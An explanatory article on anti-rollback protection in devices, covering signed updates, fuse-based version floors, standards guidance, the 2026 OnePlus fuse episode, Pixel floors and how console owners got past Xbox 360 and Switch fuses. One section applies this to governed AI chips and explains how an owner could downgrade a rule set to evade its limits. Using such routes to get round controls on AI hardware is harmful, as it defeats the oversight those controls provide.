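# Anti-Rollback Protection and the Reversal of Faulty Policy Updates on Chips

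## How anti-rollback protection works and why it blocks repair

Anti-rollback protection is any mechanism that makes a device reject software older than a minimum version recorded in the device. Manufacturers build it into phones, games consoles, servers and industrial controllers, mostly because old software has publicly known vulnerabilities, and a device that still accepts that software remains exposed to them. The protection can also block repair, because the obvious remedy for a faulty release is to reinstall the previous one, which the device may reject.

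### Signed updates and the downgrade attack

Most modern devices check the origin of an update before installing it. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key. The device uses the matching public key, installed at the factory, to confirm that the release came from the holder of the private key and has not been altered since. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), describes the usual arrangement in a draft advisory for manufacturers. The manufacturer signs a short description of the update, which includes its file size and its hash (a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes), and the device treats everything between itself and the manufacturer, including download servers, as untrusted. An attacker who takes over a server can withhold updates but cannot forge them.

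A valid signature shows who made a release, but not whether the maker still endorses it. If release 10 of a product closes a security hole in release 9, the signature on release 9 stays valid, because it is a fixed mathematical relation between a file and a key. An attacker can therefore keep a copy of release 9, install it and use the published hole without forging anything. Installing an older, validly signed version to regain its weaknesses or looser rules is called a downgrade attack, or often a rollback attack. The manufacturer could withdraw the signing key, but that would also void every good release signed with it. An expiry date in the signed description, which ENISA also recommends, helps against someone who replays an old update offer, provided the attacker cannot set back the device's clock.

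Attackers roll back firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware, mostly because it saves effort. *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, a guide from PSA Certified, an industry certification scheme for connected devices, points out that exploiting a well-known flaw in old firmware is much easier than finding a fresh one in new firmware, so attackers will typically try to undo a device's updates. Protection against this is missing more often than one might expect. *Spill the TeA* (Busch, Mao and Payer, 2024) collected 35,541 trusted applications, the small signed programs that handle sensitive work in a protected part of a phone's processor, and found "severe deficiencies" in rollback prevention across the mobile ecosystem. The problem also occurs outside phones. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Wall Connector Firmware Downgrade Vulnerability*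 (2025), the car charger's upgrade function had no anti-downgrade mechanism, so a person standing next to it could load older firmware and, by combining that with other flaws, run their own code. Tesla fixed this in firmware 24.44.3.

### The acceptance rule and the row of fuses

The defence is a comparison. The device stores a number, the floor, which is the lowest version it will still accept. Each release carries a version number inside its signed part, where nobody can edit it without breaking the signature. The device accepts a release only if

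version of the release ≥ floor.

Anti-rollback protection accepts a version equal to the minimum, so an owner can always reinstall the minimum version. *Anti-Rollback*, a document from the chipmaker Microchip, states that the chip launches a boot program only if the program's version is the same as or higher than the one in one-time programmable memory.

The comparison protects nothing if an attacker can overwrite the floor with a lower number. Designers therefore want to store the floor in a monotonic counter, which can rise but not fall. *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, Ban's design note for Arm's firmware for small processors, lists the properties that Arm's specification requires of such a counter. Only trusted software may increase it, nothing may decrease it, it must keep its value through power loss for the life of the device, and it must stop at its maximum rather than wrap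 round to zero.

Fuses provide these properties with almost no extra work. A fuse here is a one-time programmable bit in a chip. It starts as 0, software can change it once to 1 ("blow" or "burn" it), and nothing can change it back. The floor is the number of blown bits. With four fuses, the possible states are 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111, for floors of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Engineers call this a thermometer code because the row of ones grows like the mercury in a thermometer. Four bits of ordinary binary could represent sixteen values instead of five, but ordinary binary doesn't work with fuses because counting from 1 to 2 means going from 01 to 10, which requires the right-hand bit to return to 0. In the thermometer code, every step up only adds a one.

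This waste uses up the supply of available floors. One Microchip part gives its anti-rollback counter 256 fuses, which the hardware decodes into an 8-bit value marking the minimum acceptable firmware revision. Microsoft's Azure Sphere, a platform for connected devices, has far fewer fuses to spare. PennyO (2020) explains in *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* that Microsoft blows a fuse only when necessary because the platform's security subsystem has a limited number.

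NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and other embedded uses, are the plain textbook example. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* calls the method ratcheting and works with two numbers, a software version stored with each component and a hardware version stored in fuses. At every start the boot software compares them:

- If they are equal, the component loads.
- If the software version is higher, the component loads and the boot software burns fuses until the hardware version matches.
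- If the software version is lower, the start-up stops.

Versions go up one step at a time, and each step uses up one fuse. The board has four groups of 32 fuses, which allows 128 steps over its life.

On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, the fuses directly protect only a signed configuration table that the board reads early in start-up. There are not enough fuses for the many components that load afterwards, so the table lists their minimum versions. NVIDIA demonstrates this with UEFI, the program that hands over to the operating system. An engineer installs version 3 of UEFI, then overwrites it with version 1 without changing the table. At the next start, the board reports that it found version 1 instead of the expected version 3, and stops. From this description, whoever holds the signing key could presumably issue a newer table with a lower minimum version for UEFI, so the minimum would be permanent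 only for everyone else.

Automatic fuse burning is off by default, and a customer has to burn a separate opt-in fuse to turn it on. If a board keeps two copies of the table, the lower of their version numbers determines whether the floor rises, so updating one copy should not leave the other below the floor.

### Release number, security version number and floor

It is easy to talk about "the version" of a device and mean any of three numbers, which move at different times.

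| Number | Where it is | When it changes | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release number | In the release | With every release | Yes, whenever the device installs an older release |
| Security version number (SVN) | In the signed part of the release | Only when the manufacturer wants older releases refused | Yes, within limits: an older release may carry a lower one |
| Floor | In the device | When the device commits | No |

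Committing raises the floor, after which the device refuses earlier versions. Some manufacturers use the release number as the SVN, so every release can raise the floor. Ban recommends keeping the two numbers separate. The manufacturer then must increase the SVN when a release fixes a security flaw but can otherwise leave it unchanged, and if two releases have the same SVN, either can replace the other. Data-centre chips, discussed later, go further and store the running version and the minimum version as separate values.

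For example, a manufacturer ships three releases and uses the release number as the SVN. Release 9 has a known vulnerability, release 10 fixes it, and release 11 adds a feature but crashes under load. The device is running release 11.

| | Floor left at 9 | Floor raised to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner installs 10 to escape the crashes | Accepted | Refused |
| Attacker installs 9 to regain the hole | Accepted | Refused |
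| Remedy for the fault | Reinstall 10, or wait for 12 | Wait for 12 |

If the floor is 9, the owner can go back to an earlier release and be working again within minutes, but an attacker can also go back to an earlier release to reopen the security hole. If the floor is 11, the hole is permanently closed, but the device keeps crashing until the manufacturer produces release 12. The manufacturer can do this without new engineering by signing the contents of release 10 again under the number 12, which the device will accept as a new release. Only the holder of the signing key can do this. If release 11 also broke the part of the device that installs updates, even the reissued version can't be installed by ordinary means. The update has then bricked the device, meaning that it can't start or be repaired in the usual way.

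A separate SVN lets this owner return to release 10. Suppose release 9 has an SVN of 1, releases 10 and 11 have an SVN of 2, and the floor is 2. Release 10 then passes and release 9 does not. This works because release 11 fixed no security flaw. If it had fixed a second flaw as well as introducing the crashes, the manufacturer would have had to give it an SVN of 3, and with the floor at 3 the owner would be stuck again. ENISA advises, for other reasons, shipping security fixes separately from functional changes. This case adds some support for that advice, because the owner can undo a feature release that carries no security fix.

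### One request, two purposes

In both columns of the second table, the owner and the attacker get the same result. No other way of comparing version numbers would distinguish them in general, because both present a genuine, signed file with a version number lower than the current one, and nothing in the file records why they want to install it. To accept the owner's request and reject the attacker's, the device needs information from outside the file. This could be authority (who is asking), timing (how soon after the update they ask) or fresh evidence (what a trusted party currently says about the old version).

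Guidance documents usually recommend allowing rollback only with authorization. PSA Certified says that rollback "should be possible for recovery purposes but only if authorized". In practice, the device then requires a second credential in addition to the signature on the old release. The difficulty is then protecting that credential, because anyone who steals it can restore the old releases it covers.

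MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* compares two schedules for raising the version floor. (MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of security weaknesses. This page is MID-030 in EMB3D, its threat catalogue for embedded devices.) Under automatic update on reset, the device raises the floor as soon as the new firmware has passed its signature checks and loaded. This gives an attacker no time to roll the firmware back, but if the new firmware has errors, the user cannot return to the last good copy. Under update on command, the device waits for a secure message from a management service, which sends it once the new version has shown no faults. Until the update is committed in this way, the device is in a trial period, and the user can still revert to the old firmware. An attacker can also revert it during this period, or try to prolong the period. Trusted Firmware-A's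 *Threat Model for TF-A with PSA FWU or TBBR FWU support*, written for Arm's firmware for larger processors, describes an attacker who tampers with the record of an update's status so that the new firmware stays in its trial period forever and the floor never rises. The software has no defence against this and relies on the hardware to protect the record. MITRE adds that blocking the completion message can also work as a denial-of-service attack, because the device may never accept the new firmware and never begin operating.

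The trial can also catch only the faults that appear while it runs. Ban advises that a device which supports reversion should raise its counter only after a test run and a successful health check. This check finds firmware that fails to start, but it misses a fault that appears under an unusual load three weeks later.

Remote attestation moves the decision about which software to trust from the device to a service. Azure Sphere devices must pass attestation every 24 hours. Each device sends Microsoft's service a signed statement about the software it is running, bound to a one-time value from the service so that old statements can't be reused. As PennyO describes it, software can be valid but still untrusted, in which case the device receives a certificate that only lets it fetch an update. The service can withdraw trust from one file, one release or a range of releases, whereas a blown fuse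 blocks everything before a given point. Microsoft could in principle also restore trust later, which a fuse doesn't allow. However, the device then depends on a connection and on whoever runs the service.

### What the standards ask for

Official guidance appears to conflict on downgrades. PSA Certified cites the European standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, as the authority for preventing them, and the American baseline, NISTIR 8259A, as the authority for allowing them. The original wording of both documents is softer than this comparison implies.

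Under provision 5.3-2 of the European text by ETSI (2020), the telecommunications standards body, a device that is not too constrained "shall have an update mechanism for the secure installation of updates". Secure installation means adequate measures to stop an attacker from misusing the mechanism. ETSI mentions anti-rollback only as an example of such a measure, writing that a policy based on version checking "can be used to prevent downgrade attacks". Because ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and not "can", a manufacturer could satisfy the provision without anti-rollback. The sister specification from ETSI (2024) keeps the sentence, still as an example, and the same clause describes spare memory banks and recovery partitions that return a device to "a known good version" after an automatic update fails.

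The American document is *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists among the common elements of software updating the ability "for authorized entities to roll back updated software to a previous version". Its rationale notes that some organisations may want rollback in case an update disrupts critical applications, while others may prefer to remove the risk that someone returns the software to a vulnerable version, on purpose or by accident. Manufacturers may implement the baseline's capabilities in full, in part or not at all. The baseline remains current, as *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as a companion part.

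A device that accepts old versions only from an authorised party would satisfy both texts, so they do not contradict each other. Neither specifies how the device should recognise that party, which is the hard part. ENISA, writing six years after the American baseline, puts both demands into a single table. One row lists protected counters against "older but validly signed updates", with an exception for a "controlled process", and another lists fallback to a known-good version. The table leaves the design of the controlled process to the manufacturer. Such a process is needed because updates can be faulty even when no attacker is involved. The advisory's example is the 2024 update to CrowdStrike's security software, which crashed computers on a wide scale.

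### When the floor itself disables the device

An attacker can also exploit a floor that can only rise. If the newest signed release is 11 and an attacker raises the floor to 100, the device refuses every existing release, and if the floor is stored in fuses, nobody can lower it again. MITRE, which recommends anti-rollback protection, warns that an attacker who can spoof the anti-rollback reference and increase it could leave the device inoperable, so only authorised software should be able to change it. MITRE also advises designers to consider carefully whether the mitigation suits their product, which is unusual for a measure it classes as foundational.

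MITRE's *Security Version Number Mutable to Older Versions*, an entry in its list of common weaknesses, treats the two failures as one. An adversary who can modify the stored number can lower it to permit a downgrade or raise it to block future upgrades. The entry recommends fuses with tight control over who may write to them. Fuses completely prevent the number from being lowered, but only the access control protects against raising it, and any increase made by an attacker or by the manufacturer's mistake is permanent.

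### From faulty code to a faulty rule

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would apply the same machinery to rules. Chips for AI data centres would carry a rule set, a signed policy that specifies which uses to allow, and would enforce it on their owners. One such proposal is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The rules would have to be updatable, since nobody can write today the limits that will make sense in five years. An owner who dislikes the latest rule set then has a motive to reinstall an earlier, looser one, which is a downgrade attack, and anti-rollback protection is the natural defence. But a mistaken rule set, once committed, could stop every chip that received it. Such a mistake would also be a different kind of fault from the crashes of release 11. Faulty code doesn't do what its programmers intended, and often crashes or fails to start, whereas a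 faulty rule can run on code that works perfectly. The chip starts, passes its health check and applies the rule correctly, but refuses a hospital's legitimate job or permits one that its writers meant to forbid.

Guidance on ordinary equipment has begun to treat policies as needing their own minimum version. ENISA counts configuration and policy updates among the things an update mechanism delivers. ETSI's *Require anti-rollback/downgrade protection for security-relevant configuration and policies*, a comment on a draft standard for network management systems, proposes a policy version number that can only rise, with an "explicit, logged administrative override" for going back. This text is a proposal and not part of the standard. The arrangement is sensible for a company network, where the administrator wants the policy enforced. On a governed AI chip, the administrator works for the owner,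 whom the policy is meant to restrain, so an override would let the owner carry out the downgrade attack with permission.

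## The OnePlus fuse of January 2026

In January 2026, developers warned that some OnePlus phones would permanently stop working if their owners installed older software. OnePlus is a Chinese phone maker whose parent company is OPPO, and people who like to modify their phones had favoured it for years. It had even published official packages for downgrading a phone from Android 16 to Android 15. DroidWin's *Downgrade OnePlus from Android 16 to 15/OxygenOS 16 to 15*, a guide on a site for people who modify Android phones, recommended these packages as the easier and safer way to downgrade. It listed bugs in an early test release of Android 16 among the reasons to do so. The phone could restart when its owner answered a call on a Bluetooth headset, and the camera crashed when switched to macro mode.

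### Which phones, and what people reported

The warning came from AdaUnlocked, a member of the XDA developer forum. DroidWin repeated it, and Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) brought it to a wider audience on 19 January. According to these accounts, installing new builds of ColorOS, the system OnePlus uses in China, immediately blew a fuse that stopped the phone from running older builds. OxygenOS, the version for other countries, seemed unaffected at first.

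The forum post, quoted in 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software*, said that installing any earlier ColorOS, OxygenOS or custom ROM (a third-party version of Android) would "HARD BRICK" the phone, and that the existing repair tools would fail. The press reports describe few phones that were actually damaged. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions one OnePlus 13 owner in the thread who had to get a new motherboard. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* records that OnePlus then removed its downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13 and 12, and warns that even the official downgrade method might now brick a phone.

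Outsiders could check part of the story because a build's security version number (SVN) can be read from its boot files. Phone enthusiasts call this number the anti-rollback index, and small programs such as *arbscan 0.1.1* extract it. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* gives the results of an automated scan from 2 February, which the table shows alongside the earlier reports.

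| Phone | Build reported to raise the floor | SVN in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 | 16.0.3.501 | 1 in all four regions |
| OnePlus 12 | 16.0.3.500 | 1 in all four regions |
| OnePlus 15 | 16.0.3.503 | 0 in all four regions |
| OnePlus 13T | 16.0.3.501 | Not scanned |
| Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro | 16.0.3.500 | Not scanned |

The scan supports the forum on the OnePlus 13 and shows that both the global builds and the Chinese one carried the higher number. On the OnePlus 15, it contradicts both the press and DroidWin's own list of builds to avoid, which marks .503 as "Fused". Either the list is wrong or the scanner missed something. danielspringer.at's *Firmware archive ROM archive OTA resolver*, which runs a similar check, cautions that a build without a warning may still have a raised number, because a manufacturer could implement the protection in a way the tool misses.

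### Why the phone doesn't start

OnePlus did not explain the mechanism. The affected phones use Qualcomm processors, and the place of the SVN in the boot files, together with the reported failures, suggests this sequence:

1. The update writes new boot files with an SVN of 1 into the phone's storage.
2. At the next start, permanent code in the processor accepts the files, and the boot software blows a fuse to raise the floor from 0 to 1, much as on NVIDIA's Jetson boards.
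3. Later the owner installs an older build, which overwrites the boot files with ones whose SVN is 0.
4. At the next start the processor rejects these files. Android doesn't load, and neither do the recovery menu and fastboot (the mode in which a computer can reinstall the system over USB), because both come later in the start-up.

The remaining repair mode, Qualcomm's Emergency Download mode (EDL), works at a lower level than all of these. It lets a computer send the processor a small signed program, which repairers call a firehose programmer, to rewrite the phone's storage. The processor presumably applies the same version check to the programmer as to the boot files. That would explain the forum post's prediction that existing programmers, which were also old signed files, would fail.

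DroidWin explained the failure differently, arguing that software can't fix what is "broken" in hardware and that only a new motherboard would help. That seems too strong, because a blown fuse is a record rather than damage, and a phone with one runs current software perfectly well. The processor ought to accept a programmer and boot files with an SVN of 1. DroidWin itself says that EDL can still repair phones that died for other reasons, with firmware from the new builds, though that firmware was very hard to find. By late 2026 an EDL package for the Ace 5 at build 16.0.3.500 was circulating, and Springer, in *OTA TOOLS*, counted 616 downloads of it. That count doesn't measure successful repairs, so it remains unclear whether the package revives a phone that died from a downgrade.

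In the sequence above, the update blows the fuse, and a later downgrade fails because the fuse has already blown. An owner who installs the update and never downgrades will notice nothing. DroidWin's guide and 9to5Google both say instead that the downgrade blows the fuse.

### Refusing an old version and bricking on it

Two phones can apply the same acceptance rule, yet one shows an error message and the other stops working, because they compare the anti-rollback numbers at different times. If the installer compares them before it writes anything, it can stop, and the phone keeps the software it had. If the first comparison happens at the next start, the old files have already replaced the newer ones, and rejecting them leaves the phone with nothing to run. Android Authority's opinion piece *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026) argues that a friendlier design would report a failed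 installation, whereas OnePlus owners feared being left with an unusable $900 phone.

The check at start-up has to stay because an attacker may write to the storage without using the installer. But adding a check to the installer would not weaken security, since it would block only files that the processor would reject anyway. The floor could therefore have kept owners from returning to old software without disabling their phones.

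Which software makes the comparison also matters. Android has its own rollback check, part of a start-up procedure called Verified Boot. Appuals' *How to Find Xiaomi Rollback Index and Avoid ARB Bricks* explains that owners can switch this check off by unlocking the bootloader, the program that starts Android, but can't switch off the one that the phone maker Xiaomi added. Xiaomi's rollout went much as OnePlus's did later. According to DroidWin, Xiaomi put the protection into a test release without telling anyone, and many people then downgraded and bricked their phones. Those phones went into Emergency Download mode, where only holders of an authorised Xiaomi account could revive them.

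### What "temporarily paused" could mean

Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), published on 27 January, quoted OnePlus as saying that it had "temporarily paused the ability to downgrade" to strengthen security and would restore it in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its after-sales service. OnePlus also confirmed that the pause applied to OxygenOS.

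The statement did not mention a fuse, dead phones or any particular vulnerability. It gave the builds as 16.0.2.50x, probably by mistake, since the ones that developers had flagged all begin with 16.0.3. The fuse is therefore an inference, though a good one given the scans. The claim that only a new motherboard helps is a weaker inference, and any explanation of OnePlus's motive is a guess.

Sattelberg, in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon*, expected downgrades to return in a month or two. But a software update can't restore a blown fuse, so the old builds could not work again on a OnePlus 13. OnePlus could keep its promise only by packing an older version of Android with boot files whose SVN is 1 and signing the result as a new build.

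There are signs that OnePlus did this. DroidWin reported that downgrade packages were gradually reappearing in OnePlus's own downgrade tool. DroidWin's *Which OnePlus Firmware to Avoid for Anti Rollback* also includes an Android 15 build, 15.0.0.862, among those that blow the fuse on the OnePlus 12 and 13. DroidWin lists it as a danger to people whose fuse is intact, but someone whose fuse has already blown should be able to use it to return to Android 15, since it has a number the phone accepts. The offer of help from after-sales service also makes more sense if such builds already existed.

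The floor stayed in place. In *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, a thread on the forum of the third-party system /e/OS, the owner of a European OnePlus 13 found that 16.0.0.210 was the last build with an SVN of 0. The owner also found that a build with the April 2026 security fixes still had an SVN of 1. This owner had installed 15.0.0.864 before 16.0.0.210, so 864 can't have raised the floor, even though it has a higher release number than the suspect 862. A careful owner therefore has to read the SVN from the file rather than infer it from the release number.

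Custom ROMs became usable again in the same way. The same owner checked that /e/OS now carried an SVN of 1 and installed it over the April build, and the phone worked. In *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, a thread about a similar system called iodéOS, a developer of unofficial builds also reasoned that installing a ROM is not a rollback if the numbers match. These projects don't have OnePlus's signing key, so they presumably include OnePlus's newer boot files.

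The word "paused" may have been literally true for the OnePlus 15. If the scan is right that the phone's builds still had an SVN of 0, something other than the fuse was blocking downgrades, and OnePlus could lift that block.

### Google's floor for the Pixel 6

Google gave public notice when it raised a rollback floor in 2022. On 15 August, the day it released Android 13, it warned on its download page that the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a would not be able to return to existing Android 12 builds after the update, as Android Authority (2022) reported. Android Police found the reason in a message in Google's web-based installer, which said that the owner's phone had "a vulnerable version of the bootloader" and that the update would prevent such versions from being installed. Google did not say what the vulnerability was. Both notices appeared where people go to install software manually, so an owner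 who accepted the update on the phone may have seen neither.

Owners who wanted Android 12 back could use the version Google reissued on 29 August, two weeks after the Android 13 release. The images in Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* combine Android 12 with the repaired bootloader and the raised counter, so a Pixel 6 or 6 Pro on Android 13 accepts them. Google intended them only for app developers, and phones running them get no over-the-air security updates.

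The other option needed no new release from Google. XDA Developers' *How to downgrade to Android 12 from Android 13* told owners to delete the bootloader from an ordinary Android 12 package and install the rest, keeping the new bootloader. This works because the floor covers only the bootloader, which will start either version of Android. The owner has to unlock the phone and loses all the data on it. XDA Developers advised against doing this, since Android 12 would get no more monthly fixes and might not be compatible with the newer low-level firmware.

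Despite the warnings, the update could leave a phone unable to start. Pixels keep two copies of the system in separate "slots". An update goes into the unused slot, and the old copy stays in the other as a fallback. After the update to Android 13, the fallback still contained the old bootloader, which was now below the minimum version the phone would accept. If the new copy failed, the phone would switch to the old one, reject it and not start. Android Police reported that this had happened to one developer. Three days after the release, Google published instructions for updating both slots, according to 9to5Google's *Google posts additional instructions for Pixel 6 owners that flashed Android 13* (2022). Google considered the risk very low for phones with locked bootloaders because the next monthly update would overwrite the old copy, but until then those phones had no working fallback either.

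Google has since raised floors again, in May 2025 for the Pixel 6 and 8 lines and in May 2026 for the Pixel 10 line. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* repeats the instructions about the second slot for each increase. The OnePlus opinion piece treats Google as the model for handling such changes, which seems fair on warnings and documentation but is too generous on repair. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* describes years of complaints that Google does not release the tools and signed images that could revive a Pixel stuck in its deepest recovery modes.

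### Stolen phones and bad releases

The security argument applies even to owners who never modify their phones. In the downgrade attack that Android Police describes, the attacker gets in through a flaw in the current Android and uses the older version's holes to install something permanent. A version floor blocks this attack on every phone.

Android Authority mentions an unsubstantiated claim that a vulnerability let someone wipe a stolen OnePlus phone and sell it as fully working. OnePlus neither confirmed nor denied it. If the claim is true, the repair tools may have been part of the problem, because a program that can rewrite a phone's storage without its password is as useful to a thief as to an owner. An anti-rollback floor that blocks old versions of these programs stops both from using them.

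DroidWin was unconvinced and asked why a genuine security measure would be temporary. A possible answer is that the ban on the old boot files is permanent, but users lose the old Android only until OnePlus reissues it with new boot files. The opinion piece instead suggests a commercial motive: stopping resellers who buy cheap Chinese phones and install the global software on them. Restricting access to the repair tools could well help stop them. The fuse would do little, because the Chinese and global builds for the OnePlus 13 have the same SVN, which is the only measure of age the processor compares.

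But the fuse also stops people from undoing an update, and OnePlus soon gave an example of why they might want to. In May 2026 it halted two OxygenOS updates. PhoneArena's *Latest OxygenOS updates turn OnePlus phones into bricks* quotes the company's explanation that "a small number of devices" had trouble restarting and booting after installing them. Two days after Android Authority reported the halt, its *OnePlus ends update pause, says you can use your device with confidence* (2026) reported that OnePlus now traced the fault to a build it had never sent to customers.

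If the fault had been in a public build, the fuse would not have kept the owner of a OnePlus 13 on that build. The builds from January onwards that owners checked all have an SVN of 1, so they can replace one another, provided the owner has the package and a way to install it. The harm came only with the release that raised the floor. Someone who installed 16.0.3.501 in January and found that it drained the battery had no earlier build to return to, and could only wait for OnePlus to sign one.

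## Game console fuses and the service modes that got around them

Games consoles had version floors in fuses almost twenty years before the OnePlus 13 did, and the attackers their makers wanted to stop were often the consoles' owners. *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque* (Benadjila and Renard, 2015), a study from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that a console maker earns its money from games and from the licences that developers buy, so it wants the console to run only programs it has signed. An owner who wants to run Linux, a home-made program or a copied game therefore needs a security hole. Once the maker closes the hole, the owner may try a downgrade attack to get it back.

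### The Xbox 360's ten bad weeks

On 31 October 2006 Microsoft released version 4532 of the Xbox 360's system software. It had an error in the hypervisor, the small program that runs with the highest privileges and decides what other code may run. Games request services from the hypervisor by number. The hypervisor checked only half of the number's digits to see whether it was within range, but then used all of them. An attacker could therefore choose a number that passed the check and made the hypervisor run the attacker's code.

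*Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2007), an advisory signed "Anonymous Hacker", gives a timeline of the flaw's disclosure. The finder had unsigned code running by 16 November, demonstrated it in public on 30 December and gave Microsoft the details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft released a fixed version, 4552, on 9 January, and the finder published everything on 28 February.

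By then most consoles that connected to Microsoft's online service had presumably installed the fix, so the published flaw was useful mainly to people who could downgrade to 4532 or its successor, 4548. *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012) describes this as the usual pattern, in which downgrading becomes worth trying once someone has found a flaw and the maker has patched it. The pattern lasted unusually long on the Xbox 360. The two releases were current for ten weeks but remained the target for years, because the rest of the hypervisor was so good. Benadjila and Renard knew of no other public flaw in it by 2015, and *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 1* (icode4.coffee) describes a new one found only later.

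### Eighty updates and a counter

The Xbox 360's processor has 768 fuses in twelve groups of 64. Five of the groups count system updates, and each update blows four fuses, so there are enough for 80 updates. According to Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page by hobbyists who ran Linux on the console, Microsoft first intended to blow fuses only when an update closed a critical hole, but then blew them at every update. In effect, it had planned a separate security version number but used the release number instead.

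Free60 is inconsistent about when updates began blowing fuses. Its page on fuses gives 4598 as the first update to do so, while its page on a related circuit gives 4552 as the oldest version an updated console accepts.

The console compares the fuses with a counter that sits beside the system software in ordinary rewritable storage. It starts only if

updates recorded in fuses ≤ counter in storage.

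If an owner copies the console's whole storage, installs an update and then restores the copy, the old counter comes back along with the old software. The fuses then record one more update than the counter, so the console stops and shows the red lights that owners called the "red ring of death".

A counter in rewritable storage would be easy to edit, so Microsoft protected it with a tag, a short code that the console computes from the counter, part of the boot software and a secret 128-bit key. Each console creates its own key at random when it first starts and burns it into its fuses. The console compares the counter with fuses that can't be restored, so someone who wants to run an old version could try attaching a higher counter to it. Producing a tag that matches the new counter takes the key, and Free60 explains that owners who had learned their console's key could run older versions.

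Another group of fuses sets the minimum version of an early boot program. The program's version number is in the part that Microsoft signs, so having the console's own key doesn't help anyone change it. Microsoft reserved this group for critical fixes because it has few fuses.

The update floor also had to exclude releases before 4532, even though they did not have the flaw. An owner who got back to one of them could have applied Microsoft's own updates until the console reached 4532, which did have it.

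### Getting past the fuses

The 2007 advisory ended by recommending that owners remove a small resistor that supplies the voltage for blowing fuses. On early consoles, this let updates install without raising the minimum software version the console would accept. Few people did it, because software could detect that the fuses no longer worked, and Microsoft could then ban the console from its online service. DeBusschere and McCambridge consider such online measures the best protection consoles had. New games also required recent updates, so keeping a modified console meant giving up some of its uses.

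Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (August 2007) reported that modders had returned a console to a flawed software version. According to Benadjila and Renard, the modders did this by forging the sixteen-byte tag and left the fuses unchanged, although Engadget described it as flashing a fuse. The console compared the forged tag with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with a correct first byte took slightly longer to fail. By measuring the delay, someone could find the bytes one at a time in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts, whereas guessing all sixteen together could take 256¹⁶ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

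Microsoft fixed the timing leak by writing a comparison that always takes the same time. It used the reserved group of fuses to set a separate minimum version for the boot program, so that an owner could not reinstall the one with the leaky comparison.

Hobbyists next got around the fuses through a mode that Microsoft had built for its factories. A newly made console has no key yet, so its counter can't have a valid tag. If the tag's data was blank, the boot program treated the console as being in a factory and skipped the comparison with the update fuses. Hobbyists discovered this mode in 2007 but couldn't exploit it, because it started only a test program on the console's original software, which didn't have the flaw. Microsoft then changed the mode so that it also applied updates, probably to let the factory test different versions. By August 2009 hobbyists had used it to start a flawed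 version on every model that existed then.

Microsoft responded in the same month by replacing the early boot program on consoles everywhere and blowing reserved fuses to block earlier versions. Benadjila and Renard report that the update bricked about one console in a thousand, but they give no cause. Replacing a program that runs so early is riskier than an ordinary update, because if the new copy fails, there may be nothing left that can start a repair. Most of the owners who lost a console had presumably never tried to downgrade anything.

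Microsoft also programmed the boot software of new models never to start versions 4532 and 4548. A blocklist like this is less restrictive than a minimum version, because an owner can still go back to any version that isn't on it. But anyone able to reinstall an older boot program can remove the list by doing so, so the boot program itself still needs a minimum version.

In 2011 hobbyists found that a very brief electrical disturbance could make the processor accept a boot program it should have rejected. On the newer, slimmer consoles they could do this before the boot software reached the fuse check, so blowing more fuses would not have stopped them. Only a redesigned model, which Benadjila and Renard date to 2014, had hardware protection.

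### The Nintendo Switch counts up to a number

Nintendo's Switch, which also has an NVIDIA processor, uses a simpler scheme much like the ratcheting on the Jetson boards. JonLuca explains in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* that the boot program checks at every start whether the number of blown fuses matches the number required for its version. It blows more fuses if too few are blown, and stops if too many are.

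| System version | Blown fuses expected on a retail console | On a development unit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 8.1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 9.0.0 to 9.0.1 | 11 | 1 |
| 9.1.0 to 9.2.0 | 12 | 1 |
| 10.0.0 to 10.0.4 | 13 | 1 |

Updating from 9.0.1 to 9.2.0 blows one fuse at the next start, bringing the total to twelve. If the owner then reinstalls 9.0.1, it won't run, because that version allows only eleven blown fuses. Going from 9.2.0 to 9.1.0 works, because both versions allow twelve.

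The fuses in a Switch track updates only approximately, although Qyriad, in a set of answers for Switch owners, describes them as counting the updates installed. Nintendo raised the required number of burned fuses for 8.1.0 but not for 9.0.1, so some updates burn no fuses, while a console that goes straight from 8.0.1 to 10.0.0 burns four at once. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a reference page kept by people who study the console, identifies the fuses reserved for this purpose.

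The boot program blows the fuse the first time the new version starts, before the owner can try it. The right-hand column of the table shows that the expected number of blown fuses on development units is one at every version listed. A games developer whose work broke under 10.0.0 should therefore have been able to go back to 9.0.0, although a customer with the same problem could not.

In 2018 security researchers published a flaw in the code that runs before the boot program. This code is built into the chip, and nobody can change it after manufacture. It includes a recovery mode, which accepts a program over USB when the console can't find working software. An error in how the mode handled USB requests let an attached computer run unsigned programs, although the mode was meant to accept only signed ones. An owner could use this to take control before the boot program counted the fuses,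 and then start any version of the console's software.

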